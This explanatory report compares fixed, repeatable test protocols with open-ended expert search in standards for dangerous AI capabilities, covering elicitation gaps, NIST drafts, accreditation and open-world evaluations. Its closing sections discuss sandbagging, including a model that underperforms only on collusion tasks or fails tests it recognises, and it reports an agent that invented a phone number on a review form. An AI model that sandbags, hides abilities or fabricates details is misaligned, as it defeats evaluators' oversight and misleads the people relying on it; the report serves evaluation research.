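# Repeatable tests and worst-case elicitation in standards for dangerous AI capabilities

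## What a repeatable test and a worst-case search each measure

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could enable grave harm, for example by carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing firms run these tests before a model is released. The results affect whether the model goes on sale and with what safeguards, so governments and companies have started to write standards for the tests. Test standards in most fields specify a fixed procedure that any competent laboratory can repeat with the same result. A dangerous-capability test, however, is meant to find the most that a model can do for a determined and skilful user, which takes open-ended effort by testers who change their methods as they go.

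### From test to decision

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists the capabilities that cause concern: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy that raises the risk of people losing control of a system. Testing whether a model has these capabilities requires different tests from measuring its propensity, which is how likely it is to use them.

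*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how tests usually inform decisions. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model succeeds, that triggers a precaution, such as holding back the release. If it fails, evaluators are reassured, because they implicitly assume that a model probably lacks a capability they could not bring out.

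A danger threshold is the level of capability at which a policy or law requires extra safeguards or review. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a typical example from company safety policies: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A tester has to turn a description like that into something measurable, often a success rate on a set of tasks.

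Getting a trained model to show what it can do takes deliberate work, called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating many answers to keep the best. Testers may also train the model further. Much of the gain comes from the scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

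All these choices are part of the protocol. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of ten governments and their testing bodies, uses "protocol" to mean the full set of procedures in an evaluation, from choosing tasks and formatting prompts to querying the model and scoring its outputs. The protocol also includes the number of attempts and the computation budget. The company that hosts the model can matter too, since different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI performance, therefore treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration.

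### What a standard requires

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or methods for common use. Conformity assessment checks whether a product, process or organisation meets those requirements, by testing, inspection or audit, and often ends in a certificate or a legal permission. Standards bodies care a great deal about agreement between laboratories, because a manufacturer that fails at one laboratory should not be able to pass by going to another.

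Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for agreement between repeated measurements, and the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the vocabulary that defines them. Under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, the same operators use the same procedure and measuring system in the same place over a short period. Under reproducibility conditions, the places, operators and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may differ too. JCGM adds that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not.

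For a test standard, it is enough that a different team can follow the same protocol and get the same result. This narrow sense of reproducibility suits a fixed protocol, which testers settle in advance and apply unchanged to every model. Worst-case testing would need reproducibility in a broader, more demanding sense, in which two teams choose their own methods and still get the same result.

Standards for AI are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, put draft voluntary guidance out for comment and described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Legal requirements are already ahead of the standards. As NAAIMES points out, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their model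 evaluations are reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test setting.

### Two quantities under one name

Let s(m, e) be the true success rate of model m under protocol e, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if testers could go on running the protocol for ever. Running a fixed protocol e₀ gives an estimate of s(m, e₀). Worst-case elicitation, which seeks the highest dangerous performance that a capable adversary could obtain, is after a different quantity:

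S(m) = the maximum of s(m, e) over every protocol e that the adversary could afford.

If the adversary could use e₀, s(m, e₀) cannot exceed S(m), because S(m) is the maximum of a set of scores that includes s(m, e₀). The difference, S(m) − s(m, e₀), is the elicitation gap.

Let T be a danger threshold. If s(m, e₀) reaches T, then S(m) does too, and the capability is present. If s(m, e₀) falls short of T, S(m) may lie on either side of it, so a low score does not show that the capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this limit is general: evaluations establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether the elicitation was the best possible. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of one class of software flaw to 71%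 when other researchers built a better scaffold for it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, argues that a developer should therefore publish its result as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions with it.

The condition that the adversary could manage e₀ does not always hold. Evaluators sometimes work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, or train it specifically for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart see this advantage as one of the few ways to justify confidence in a low score. But a high score from such a protocol may overstate what outsiders could get from the model, unless someone steals it.

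The maximum also depends on which adversary the tester has in mind. S(m) is probably much larger for a state intelligence service than for a lone amateur with a public chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to set their effort by what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve with their resources, but few testers can show that they have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer 50% on this criterion because its policy listed prompt engineering, further training and tool use but did not connect them to what any attacker would try.

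When a model might cause harm on its own initiative, no human attacker sets how thorough the test must be. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the tester must then get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, which is even harder if the model deliberately underperforms. They are less pessimistic about misuse by people, where evaluators who can search better than the likely attackers may learn something when they fail to find a capability. So a low score is sometimes good evidence, but how good depends on how e₀ compares with the attacker's best options, which the score doesn't measure.

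### What more runs can settle

Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of independent attempts, and that the danger threshold is a success rate of 50%. A protocol that allows one attempt puts the model far below the threshold. A protocol that allows 50 attempts, and counts the task as done if any of them works, gives a success rate of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Under this rule, the same model falls just below the threshold with 13 attempts (49%) and just above it with 14 (51%).

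This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A model might also average 5% because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, in which case 50 attempts at each task would still solve only 5% of the tasks. Choosing the number of attempts is also partly a judgement about how easily the attacker can try again after failing. Someone who attacks a private copy of a program loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, whereas a failed attempt in a biology laboratory may use up weeks and scarce material.

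In the other example, a model fails in all 60 runs of a test. If its true success rate were 4.9%, 60 straight failures would happen about 5% of the time, so the tester can put the rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. With 600 failures, the limit drops to about 0.5%. A rate of 4.9% per attempt would still give an attacker with 50 independent attempts a 92% chance of at least one success. To put that chance below 50% with the same confidence, the tester would need 217 failures in a row. These limits hold only for the protocol the tester ran, so no number of failures with one scaffold can limit the success rate of an attacker who has a better one.

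NIST's guidelines on measurement uncertainty (1994) divide the error of a result into random and systematic error. Random error is the difference between the result and the average of infinitely many repetitions, and systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value. Repeating a measurement reduces the influence of random error but does not change systematic error. The elicitation gap is not an error if the quantity of interest is s(m, e₀), so a laboratory can report the score as it is. If the quantity of interest is S(m), the whole gap is systematic error, and the score can only be too low, by an unknown amount.

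A measurement can be useful even if it is defined only relative to a procedure. Engineers use the Rockwell hardness of steel every day, and it is a reading from a particular indenter under a particular load. Such a score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a statement about every protocol, and a wider sample of questions does not fix this. According to Executive Gov, a trade outlet, a recent NIST publication separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. The distinction is useful, but both figures still describe the model under the prompts and tools that the tester chose.

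### Why a maximum is harder to reproduce than an average

Two laboratories that run the same protocol on the same model will get slightly different averages, and they can make the difference as small as they like by adding runs. Statistical theory tells them in advance roughly how large it should be. (Some scatter will remain in any finite test: as NAAIMES warns, outputs vary even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.)

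A worst-case search cannot guarantee that it has found a model's maximum capability, because nobody can list every protocol that an adversary could carry out. It produces the best result so far, which depends on who searched and for how long. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. If one team reaches 20% and another reaches 60%, the lower figure does not refute the higher one, because the second team may have had a better idea. If both reach 20%, they may have missed the same method. The Frontier Model Forum observes that outsiders' techniques often improve quickly after a release, so they may be able to elicit a capability some months later that they could not elicit at launch.

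Although the search itself is not reproducible, a team that finds a working protocol can write it down so that another team can run it and check the score. A finding that a capability is present can therefore meet the ordinary laboratory standard, however unusual the search was. Because a finding that nobody could elicit the capability depends on the search, it cannot meet that standard in the same way.

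Besides missing the best protocol and scoring a model too low, an expert search can score it too high, because the best result found may be partly luck. If a tester tries 20 prompts in 50 independent runs each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%, the best score will average about 42% by chance alone. Reporting that score would overstate the model's success rate by about 12 percentage points. Testing the winning prompt again on fresh tasks corrects this, because its score will tend to fall back to 30%. NAAIMES counts tuning a protocol on the same items that supply the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

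### Four positions

Supporters of fixed procedures would apply one preset protocol to every model, accepting that the score is only a lower bound so that others can check the results. Supporters of open-ended expert search would let specialists use whatever methods work to find the most a model can do, accepting that another team might have found something else. Advocates of a process standard would prescribe how testers search and keep records but let them choose the prompts and tools. Others would require every model to take a floor test, a fixed test whose score shows the least the model can do, and would have experts probe the model separately, changing their methods as they learn about it.

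## The case for fixed procedures

Supporters of fixed procedures argue that a standard must accept scores that are only lower bounds, because a regulator or a court can do little with a result that nobody else can reproduce. In standards work, a test is repeatable by definition. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for an international standard, defines testing as the strictly specified determination of a measurable characteristic by a repeatable procedure. It treats testing as one of many ways to evaluate, so an expert's open-ended probing of a model is an evaluation but not a test.

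NIST, NAAIMES and the Frontier Model Forum make these arguments about AI testing in general. One could use their arguments to support relying on fixed tests alone for dangerous capabilities, but none of the three proposes this. The Frontier Model Forum asks for proper elicitation alongside consistent protocols across models.

### Checking and contesting a result

Suppose a regulator delays a release because the model scored above a danger threshold, and the developer thinks the laboratory made a mistake. With a fixed protocol, the developer can rerun the test or pay another laboratory to do so. If each laboratory makes 600 attempts and the true success rate is 30%, their scores will differ by less than about 5 percentage points in 95% of cases. A gap of 15 points almost certainly means the laboratories did not run the same test, and they can compare settings until they find the difference.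 Outsiders who doubt a reassuring result can also rerun the test if they have access to the model and the tasks.

This kind of checking can work even when a model's answers vary. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, define reproducibility for AI as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. They propose that laboratories fix software versions and random seeds for a baseline measurement, then deliberately change conditions and report how much the result changes. Developers would supply the test environment as a package that third parties can run.

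A fixed protocol has to specify details as small as the wording of instructions and the number of runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers found that the same AI agent, given the same task under identical conditions, often succeeded on one run and failed on another. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail.

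The results of an expert search are harder to contest than those of a fixed test mainly when the experts find nothing. If a six-week search fails, a critic can only organise another search. Someone who doubts a low score on a fixed test can at least rerun the test to confirm the score, although this does not establish that the model is safe.

### The same test for every firm

Developers whose models fall under the same rule can reasonably expect the same test. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for models with a success rate above 50%. One of two equally capable models might reach 35% after its developer's tester spends two days on prompts, while the other reaches 55% after its developer's tester spends six weeks and builds a better scaffold. The second developer would then have to pay for safeguards and accept a delay because it had the better tester.

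If one evaluator tested less rigorously than another, developers would soon learn to hire the weaker one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could get one from another. Their remedy is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. A fixed protocol could also reduce the problem, because it gives the evaluator fewer ways to be lenient.

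In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary testing programme that treats every model equally in this way. NIST scores all submitted models on the same hidden data with the same metrics, and tests them in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and its stated purposes do not include measuring dangerous capabilities.

Identical procedures can still treat models unequally. A prompt that works well for one developer's models may work badly for another's, which will then score lower than they could. Low scores would harm the second developer on an ordinary benchmark, but they benefit it when high scores bring restrictions, so firms would have a reason to build models that respond badly to the official prompt.

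### Measuring change over time

Governments also want to know how fast dangerous capabilities are growing, and for that they need to hold the test constant. NAAIMES, whose guide builds on NIST's draft guidance, includes comparison between time points in its definition of comparability. Suppose that testers got a success rate of 20% from last year's model, m₁, with scaffold e₁, and 50% from this year's model, m₂, with a better scaffold, e₂. The rise of 30 points has two parts:

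s(m₂, e₂) − s(m₁, e₁) = [s(m₂, e₁) − s(m₁, e₁)] + [s(m₂, e₂) − s(m₂, e₁)].

The first bracket is the difference between the models under the old scaffold, and the second is what the new scaffold adds to the new model. Testers can separate the two only by running m₂ with e₁. If that run scores 25%, the new model gained 5 points under the old scaffold and another 25 from the new one. Running m₁ with e₂ would then show whether the new scaffold helps the older model as much.

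The constant protocol gives a clean trend, but it may be the wrong one. In this example it shows a rise of 5 points, while the best known performance rose by 30. If newer models gain most from better tools, a series of tests with old tools will understate how fast the worst case is growing. The argument therefore supports keeping one protocol in use for years, but does little to justify running only that protocol.

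### What an accredited laboratory has to show

ISO/IEC 17025 sets the general requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly, and the current edition dates from 2017. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory against the standard and specifies which kinds of work the accreditation covers. For example, accreditation for measuring lead in drinking water does not cover measuring lead in paint.

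The standard requires laboratories to use suitable methods. A laboratory that adopts a published standard method must verify that it can perform the method properly. If it develops its own method or modifies an existing one, it must validate the method, which means producing evidence that it suits its intended use. The laboratory can do this by measuring reference samples with known values, varying the conditions to see how much the result changes, or comparing its results with those of another method or laboratory.

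Laboratories must also evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements, and report it where it affects whether a product meets a limit. If 288 of 600 attempts succeed, the score is 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 52%. That interval includes a threshold of 50%, so the result could count as a pass or a fail. A laboratory that declares conformity therefore needs a decision rule that states how it accounts for the uncertainty.

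Finally, laboratories must compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. Many do so through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and looks for results that stand out. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar schemes for AI evaluators that would mix simulated cases into routine work where feasible, so that evaluators do not know when they are being tested.

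Conformity assessment depends on all this because the body that issues a certificate rarely repeats the laboratory's work. It relies on the test report, and accreditation gives it reason to trust that report. According to Kalkar and colleagues, there are not yet any criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. Even so, an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and a California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn official status as verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods.

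Kalkar and colleagues stress that an evaluator can correctly apply a documented method that cannot support the conclusion the evaluator draws from it. They cite forensic science, where reviewers have examined the empirical foundations of whole techniques separately from the skill of the people who use them. They propose that AI evaluators disclose when no validated method exists for a question.

This requirement counts against open-ended search, because validating a search would take models of known maximum capability, and nobody knows the maximum for an ordinary new model. It also limits what a fixed test can show. A laboratory could validate a fixed test as a measure of s(m, e₀), the success rate under that protocol, but not as proof that a dangerous capability is absent, however closely other laboratories reproduced the score. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a method to suit its intended use, and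 repeatability is only part of that.

### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

NIST AI 800-2 is the most detailed official attempt in the United States to make AI testing consistent. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released it as a draft on 30 January 2026, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST describes the draft's practices as preliminary.

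The NIST draft divides evaluation into three stages. In the first, evaluators define their objectives and select benchmarks. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST wants them to document what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the capability of interest directly or only a proxy. In the second stage, evaluators implement and run the evaluation. In the third, they analyse the results and report them with confidence intervals or standard errors, making no claims beyond what they tested.

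Most choices that affect elicitation belong to the second stage, where NIST sets out principles for designing a protocol. Results should support meaningful comparisons between models (comparability), and test conditions should resemble real use as far as practical (external validity). Controlling costs helps with fairness as well as budgets, because a model that uses more computation for reasoning may score higher. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft treats an AI agent's scaffold as a setting of the protocol and covers limits on tokens (the units of text that a model processes), time and money. NIST also warns evaluators that a model with internet access may find the answers online.

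The draft does not ask evaluators to treat every model identically regardless of purpose. Princeton University's comment lists performance optimization, NIST's term for elicitation, as a fourth design principle beside the other three. The comment also quotes the draft's statement that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which NIST classes as an emerging practice. Comparability and optimization can conflict, because the best prompt for one model may be a poor prompt for another. Citing AI 800-2 in support of fixed procedures is therefore incomplete without noting that NIST also allows for optimization.

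NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and expects to publish guidelines for other types of evaluation. According to Smith, the draft recommends benchmarks for structured tasks that are stable over time and have verifiable answers, and rates them as less effective for tasks that are subjective, change over time, or involve human participants. By these criteria, benchmarks suit some cyber tasks well, such as breaking into a prepared computer system to retrieve a hidden file, but are a poor fit for tasks such as helping a novice through weeks of laboratory work.

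The Box Commons, which promotes credentials for AI agents, objects that the draft does not address certification. Certifiers need defined passing thresholds and a secure record of who handled the evidence, but a company testing its own model for internal use can do without them.

NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. A final version had probably not appeared by July, when NAAIMES still cited the initial public draft. In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, titled *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until 6 October. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework describes a four-stage method by which organisations build assessments around their own objectives. An assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts an organisation wants to measure. The draft moves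 further from a common test, because two organisations could both follow the framework and run quite different tests.

### Accuracy on the questions and beyond them

A fixed test also needs a clear statement of what its score estimates. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3, separate two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Let pᵢ(m, e) be the true success rate of model m on question i under protocol e. For a benchmark of n questions:

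B(m, e) = [p₁(m, e) + … + pₙ(m, e)] / n

G(m, e) = the average of p(m, e) over the whole population of similar questions.

The same score can estimate both benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population they represent, but with different uncertainty. Suppose a model always solves 160 of 200 questions and never solves the other 40. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and further runs will not change it. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger population, its generalized accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%, which only more questions can narrow.

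The choice between B and G can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model always solves 166 of the questions. These include 18 that the first model fails, but the second model also fails 12 that the first solves. The second model is certainly 3 points better on this benchmark. Over the wider population, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to +8 points, so the first model may be as good or better.

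Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating these quantities on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. The models answered questions from three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Besides simple averages, the researchers used a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression that can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

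The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the study, describes a set of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The models answered individual questions about simple tables more consistently than those about logical fallacies. Repeated attempts help an attacker only on questions that a model gets right some of the time.

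B and G both take e as given, so neither is a maximum over protocols. Testers first found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of one class of software flaw. If they had used a random sample of 10,000 such flaws, their 95% interval would have extended less than half a percentage point either way. Other researchers later reached 71% with a better scaffold, which would have been far outside that interval.

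### Families of tests and enforceable standards

Bisconti and Galisai support technical standards, but they argue that general-purpose models are hard to cover with any single procedure. Harmful behaviour in a language model can arise from complex interactions between prompts and tools, so a single score is fragile. Testers need families of tests, together with stress tests and red-team exercises, in which people deliberately attack the system. Bisconti and Galisai call it "inherently difficult" to specify such a family precisely enough for independent laboratories to get similar results while leaving room for new techniques and threats.

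Supporters of fixed procedures reply that nobody can enforce an imprecise standard. In the European Union, a company that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex mapping a standard's clauses to legal provisions weakens the presumption and invites litigation, while a precise one lets authorities enforce consistently. The same point applies to test methods. If a clause requires "thorough elicitation", a developer and an inspector can argue for months about what counts as thorough. They can settle quickly whether the developer ran a named set of tasks with ten attempts each and a stated budget.

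This shows what regulators lose without a precise standard, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a good one yet. In its 2025 outline, NIST planned a general framework without specific technical methods because it judged that the field was developing too quickly to standardize them.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest a compromise in which standards require periodically refreshed libraries of realistic stress tests, along with adversarial testing by teams independent of the developers. Every firm could face the same version of the library between refreshes, and testers could keep results comparable over time by running the old and new versions on the same models. The library would still lag behind attackers, by as much as a year if the standards body updated it annually.

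## The case for open-ended expert search

Even if a standards body updates its test library every year, the tests are chosen before the next model exists, whereas attackers choose their methods afterwards. Someone who wants to use a new model for a cyberattack can experiment with it for a week, learn which instructions and tools work, and borrow tricks that other users have published. Supporters of open-ended search argue that testers need the same freedom to predict what such a person could achieve.

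Better drafting would not solve this problem. Suppose model A succeeds at a dangerous task in 60% of runs with one scaffold and 20% with another, while model B scores 20% with the first and 60% with the second. A standard that names one scaffold for both models will get an average of 40%, even if its authors know all four figures. A tester who chooses the scaffold to suit the model gets 60% both times. In terms of the true success rate s(m, e), the general rule is:

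maximum over e of [average over models of s(m, e)] ≤ average over models of [maximum over e of s(m, e)]

The left side is the best any single fixed protocol can do, and the right side is what an ideal tester would find by adapting to each model. They are equal only if one protocol is best for every model. The standard could require both scaffolds and count the higher score, but that would not help once somebody invents a third scaffold.

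The best methods can also be hard to guess from how people work. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task may pick up the rest from material in its prompt, so testing each skill separately could miss what the model can do with a well-prepared user. They also suggest that future models may need less scaffolding, which would make their abilities easier to bring out, though they call this prediction very uncertain. If it proves correct, the case for search would be weaker.

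### A few long tasks instead of many short ones

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, describe a kind of test that gives up most of what a fixed benchmark offers. An open-world evaluation sets an AI agent one long, realistic task, or a handful of them, and researchers then study in detail what the agent did. Five dimensions separate such tests from benchmarks:

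| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Typical open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many linked steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the capability |
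| Method of evaluation | One score across many runs | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension decides whether an evaluation counts as open-ended. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic had its Claude models write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. The agents worked in a sealed environment, but they spent two weeks on a single task, and the researchers judged the result qualitatively. The experiment cost about $20,000. The finished compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but once the code reached around 100,000 lines, the agents' bug fixes began to break features that already worked.

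At that price, the 600 attempts that give a benchmark score a narrow margin of error would cost $12 million. Kapoor and colleagues argue that testers need large samples only to measure average performance, and that a few well-resourced attempts are enough to find the most an agent can do.

A small sample can give cause for alarm about an agent's capabilities, but not much reassurance. If an agent's true success rate were below 5%, it would succeed on a single attempt less than one time in twenty, so one success in one planned attempt puts the rate above 5% with 95% confidence. But an agent that succeeds 95% of the time still fails one attempt in twenty, so a single failure shows only that the rate is probably below 95%.

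Kapoor and colleagues tried the method by asking an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a publicly available scaffold, and did two dry runs first to find faults in the set-up. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

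The researchers stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth intervention, which was avoidable, was needed because the agent had lost track of login details they had given it earlier. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which they could not have learned from a pass-or-fail score.

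The task was harmless in itself, but the researchers warned Apple four weeks before publication that people might use agents to flood the store with spam. The task's design would suit tests of misuse well. A criminal using an agent will also restart it after a crash or enter a code when a website requires one, so a test that counts such obstacles as failures will underestimate the danger. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, however, that human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved by itself.

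Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge larger drawbacks to open-world evaluations. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce a run exactly, and results from groups that run similar tests may not be comparable. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of different agents, so these tests cannot cleanly rank models. Repeating a test a year later does not give a clean trend either, because the agent will find more information online. Kapoor and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think standardization is part of what makes benchmarks a poor guide to the most advanced abilities. They want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks, not replace them.

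The lack of a ranking matters less for danger thresholds than for comparing models. A regulator applying a threshold needs to know whether one model can do a particular thing, and a documented success shows that it can, regardless of how other models would have scored.

### Two kinds of bound

Kapoor and colleagues look for what an agent can do, but regulators often want assurance that a model *cannot* do something for anyone likely to try. Redwood Research distinguishes two versions of this task, which use similar techniques but require different things from the tester.

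Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or training it further. The tester has a red team attempt the same thing and treats its best result as the upper limit. This depends on the red team having at least as much labour and skill as the adversary. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and its members are probably more skilled.

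The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. When someone publishes a better scaffold or training method, the tester has to run the search again with it. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure on its servers, so that it can still respond if the new search finds something. If the developer has released the weights publicly, the adversary is in effect everyone who works on AI, and Redwood Research doubts that any red team could stand in for them.

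The most direct argument for open-ended search is that a red team that must follow a fixed protocol can't stand in for an adversary who has no such restriction. The team's skill adds little if a standard prevents its members from using it.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses a different danger, which is that a model performs poorly in the test but does something dangerous in real use because an unforeseen input unlocks the ability. The model may have deliberately underperformed in the test, which is called sandbagging, or it may have done worse than it could because it was imitating what an ordinary person would write.

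Redwood Research describes two ways to deal with this. Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, one that its developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. They must also list the plausible reasons it might underperform, and argue that each is unlikely or that the training would have removed it. Alternatively, they can train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, the training penalises it for underperforming, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

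Small sets of tasks make the first condition hard to meet. Suppose a tester has ten dangerous tasks, uses five for training and keeps five for measurement, and one of the measurement tasks requires two models to collude. A model that sandbags only on collusion will never sandbag during training, so the training cannot correct it. Barnett and Thiergart also note that testers have no examples to train on when humans lack the ability being tested.

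For the first kind of bound, a tester mainly needs people who are better than the attackers. The second mainly requires access to the weights, suitable training data and a theory of why the model might hold back. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that success proves an ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. They are right about success, but a model that recognises a test may also fail it on purpose, and extra hours of clever prompting may not reveal this.

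### State adversaries and government testers

Redwood Research's comparison is much less favourable to evaluators when the adversary is a government. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state with large resources and specialised staff. Evaluators would also struggle to find out how far behind they are, because the relevant information is classified.

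A state may have little reason to use models that are less capable than human experts, since its own specialists can do the work. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to change if models exceed human ability or make attacks so cheap that a state can run far more of them. A tester who hasn't matched a state's skill can still report that a team of a given size and experience failed to elicit a capability, but should not present that result as a limit on what a state could do.

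Government testers are better placed than most to narrow the gap. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which released the draft guidance on benchmarks, also tests models for the US government under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government may take part and could bring knowledge of foreign capabilities that a private firm lacks.

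According to the announcement, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced, unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model with full safeguards refuses a request, the tester learns something about the safeguards but little about what an attacker could do after getting around them. NIST did not describe how CAISI searches or publish the evaluation results with the announcement, so the figure shows how much access CAISI has but not how well CAISI uses it.

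### What an unsuccessful search can show

Critics of open-ended search object that experts' failure to elicit a dangerous capability proves very little, because they may have missed the right method. Barnett and Thiergart also report that the better scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one class of software flaw brought it to 100% when the testers allowed several attempts. Experts using the old scaffold could have searched for weeks without seeing any sign that the model could do this.

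How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the capability was there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the capability, and q the probability that the search would find it if it did. If the search never produces a false alarm, the probability that the model has the capability after a failed search is:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

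Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If a search that had a 50% chance of detecting the capability finds nothing, the probability that the model has it falls to about 18%. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting it, the probability falls to about 4%. A reader who knows nothing about the search has no basis for choosing between these figures.

Records of effort supply some of that information. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the agent's logs, every human intervention and the cost. Outsiders can use the logs to check the analysis and see whether the agent failed because it lacked the skill or because a website blocked it, though they cannot repeat the run from them. It also helps to report success rates at different levels of spending. If the rate was 5% after $1,000 of computation, 12% after $5,000 and 22% after $20,000, more money would probably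 have raised it further, whereas if it stayed at 5% throughout, spending more on the same approach would probably have achieved little.

Even when the curve is flat, a better idea could still raise it. Testers can get more direct evidence about q by searching for a capability they know is there. Redwood Research describes experiments in which researchers train a model to hide an ability and then check whether the usual elicitation recovers it. If a team recovers nine out of ten such abilities, its next failure to find a capability is stronger evidence that the capability is absent than the same failure by a team that recovers three. However, the hidden abilities are artificial, and a model that has learned on its own to hold back may do so in a way that is harder to undo.

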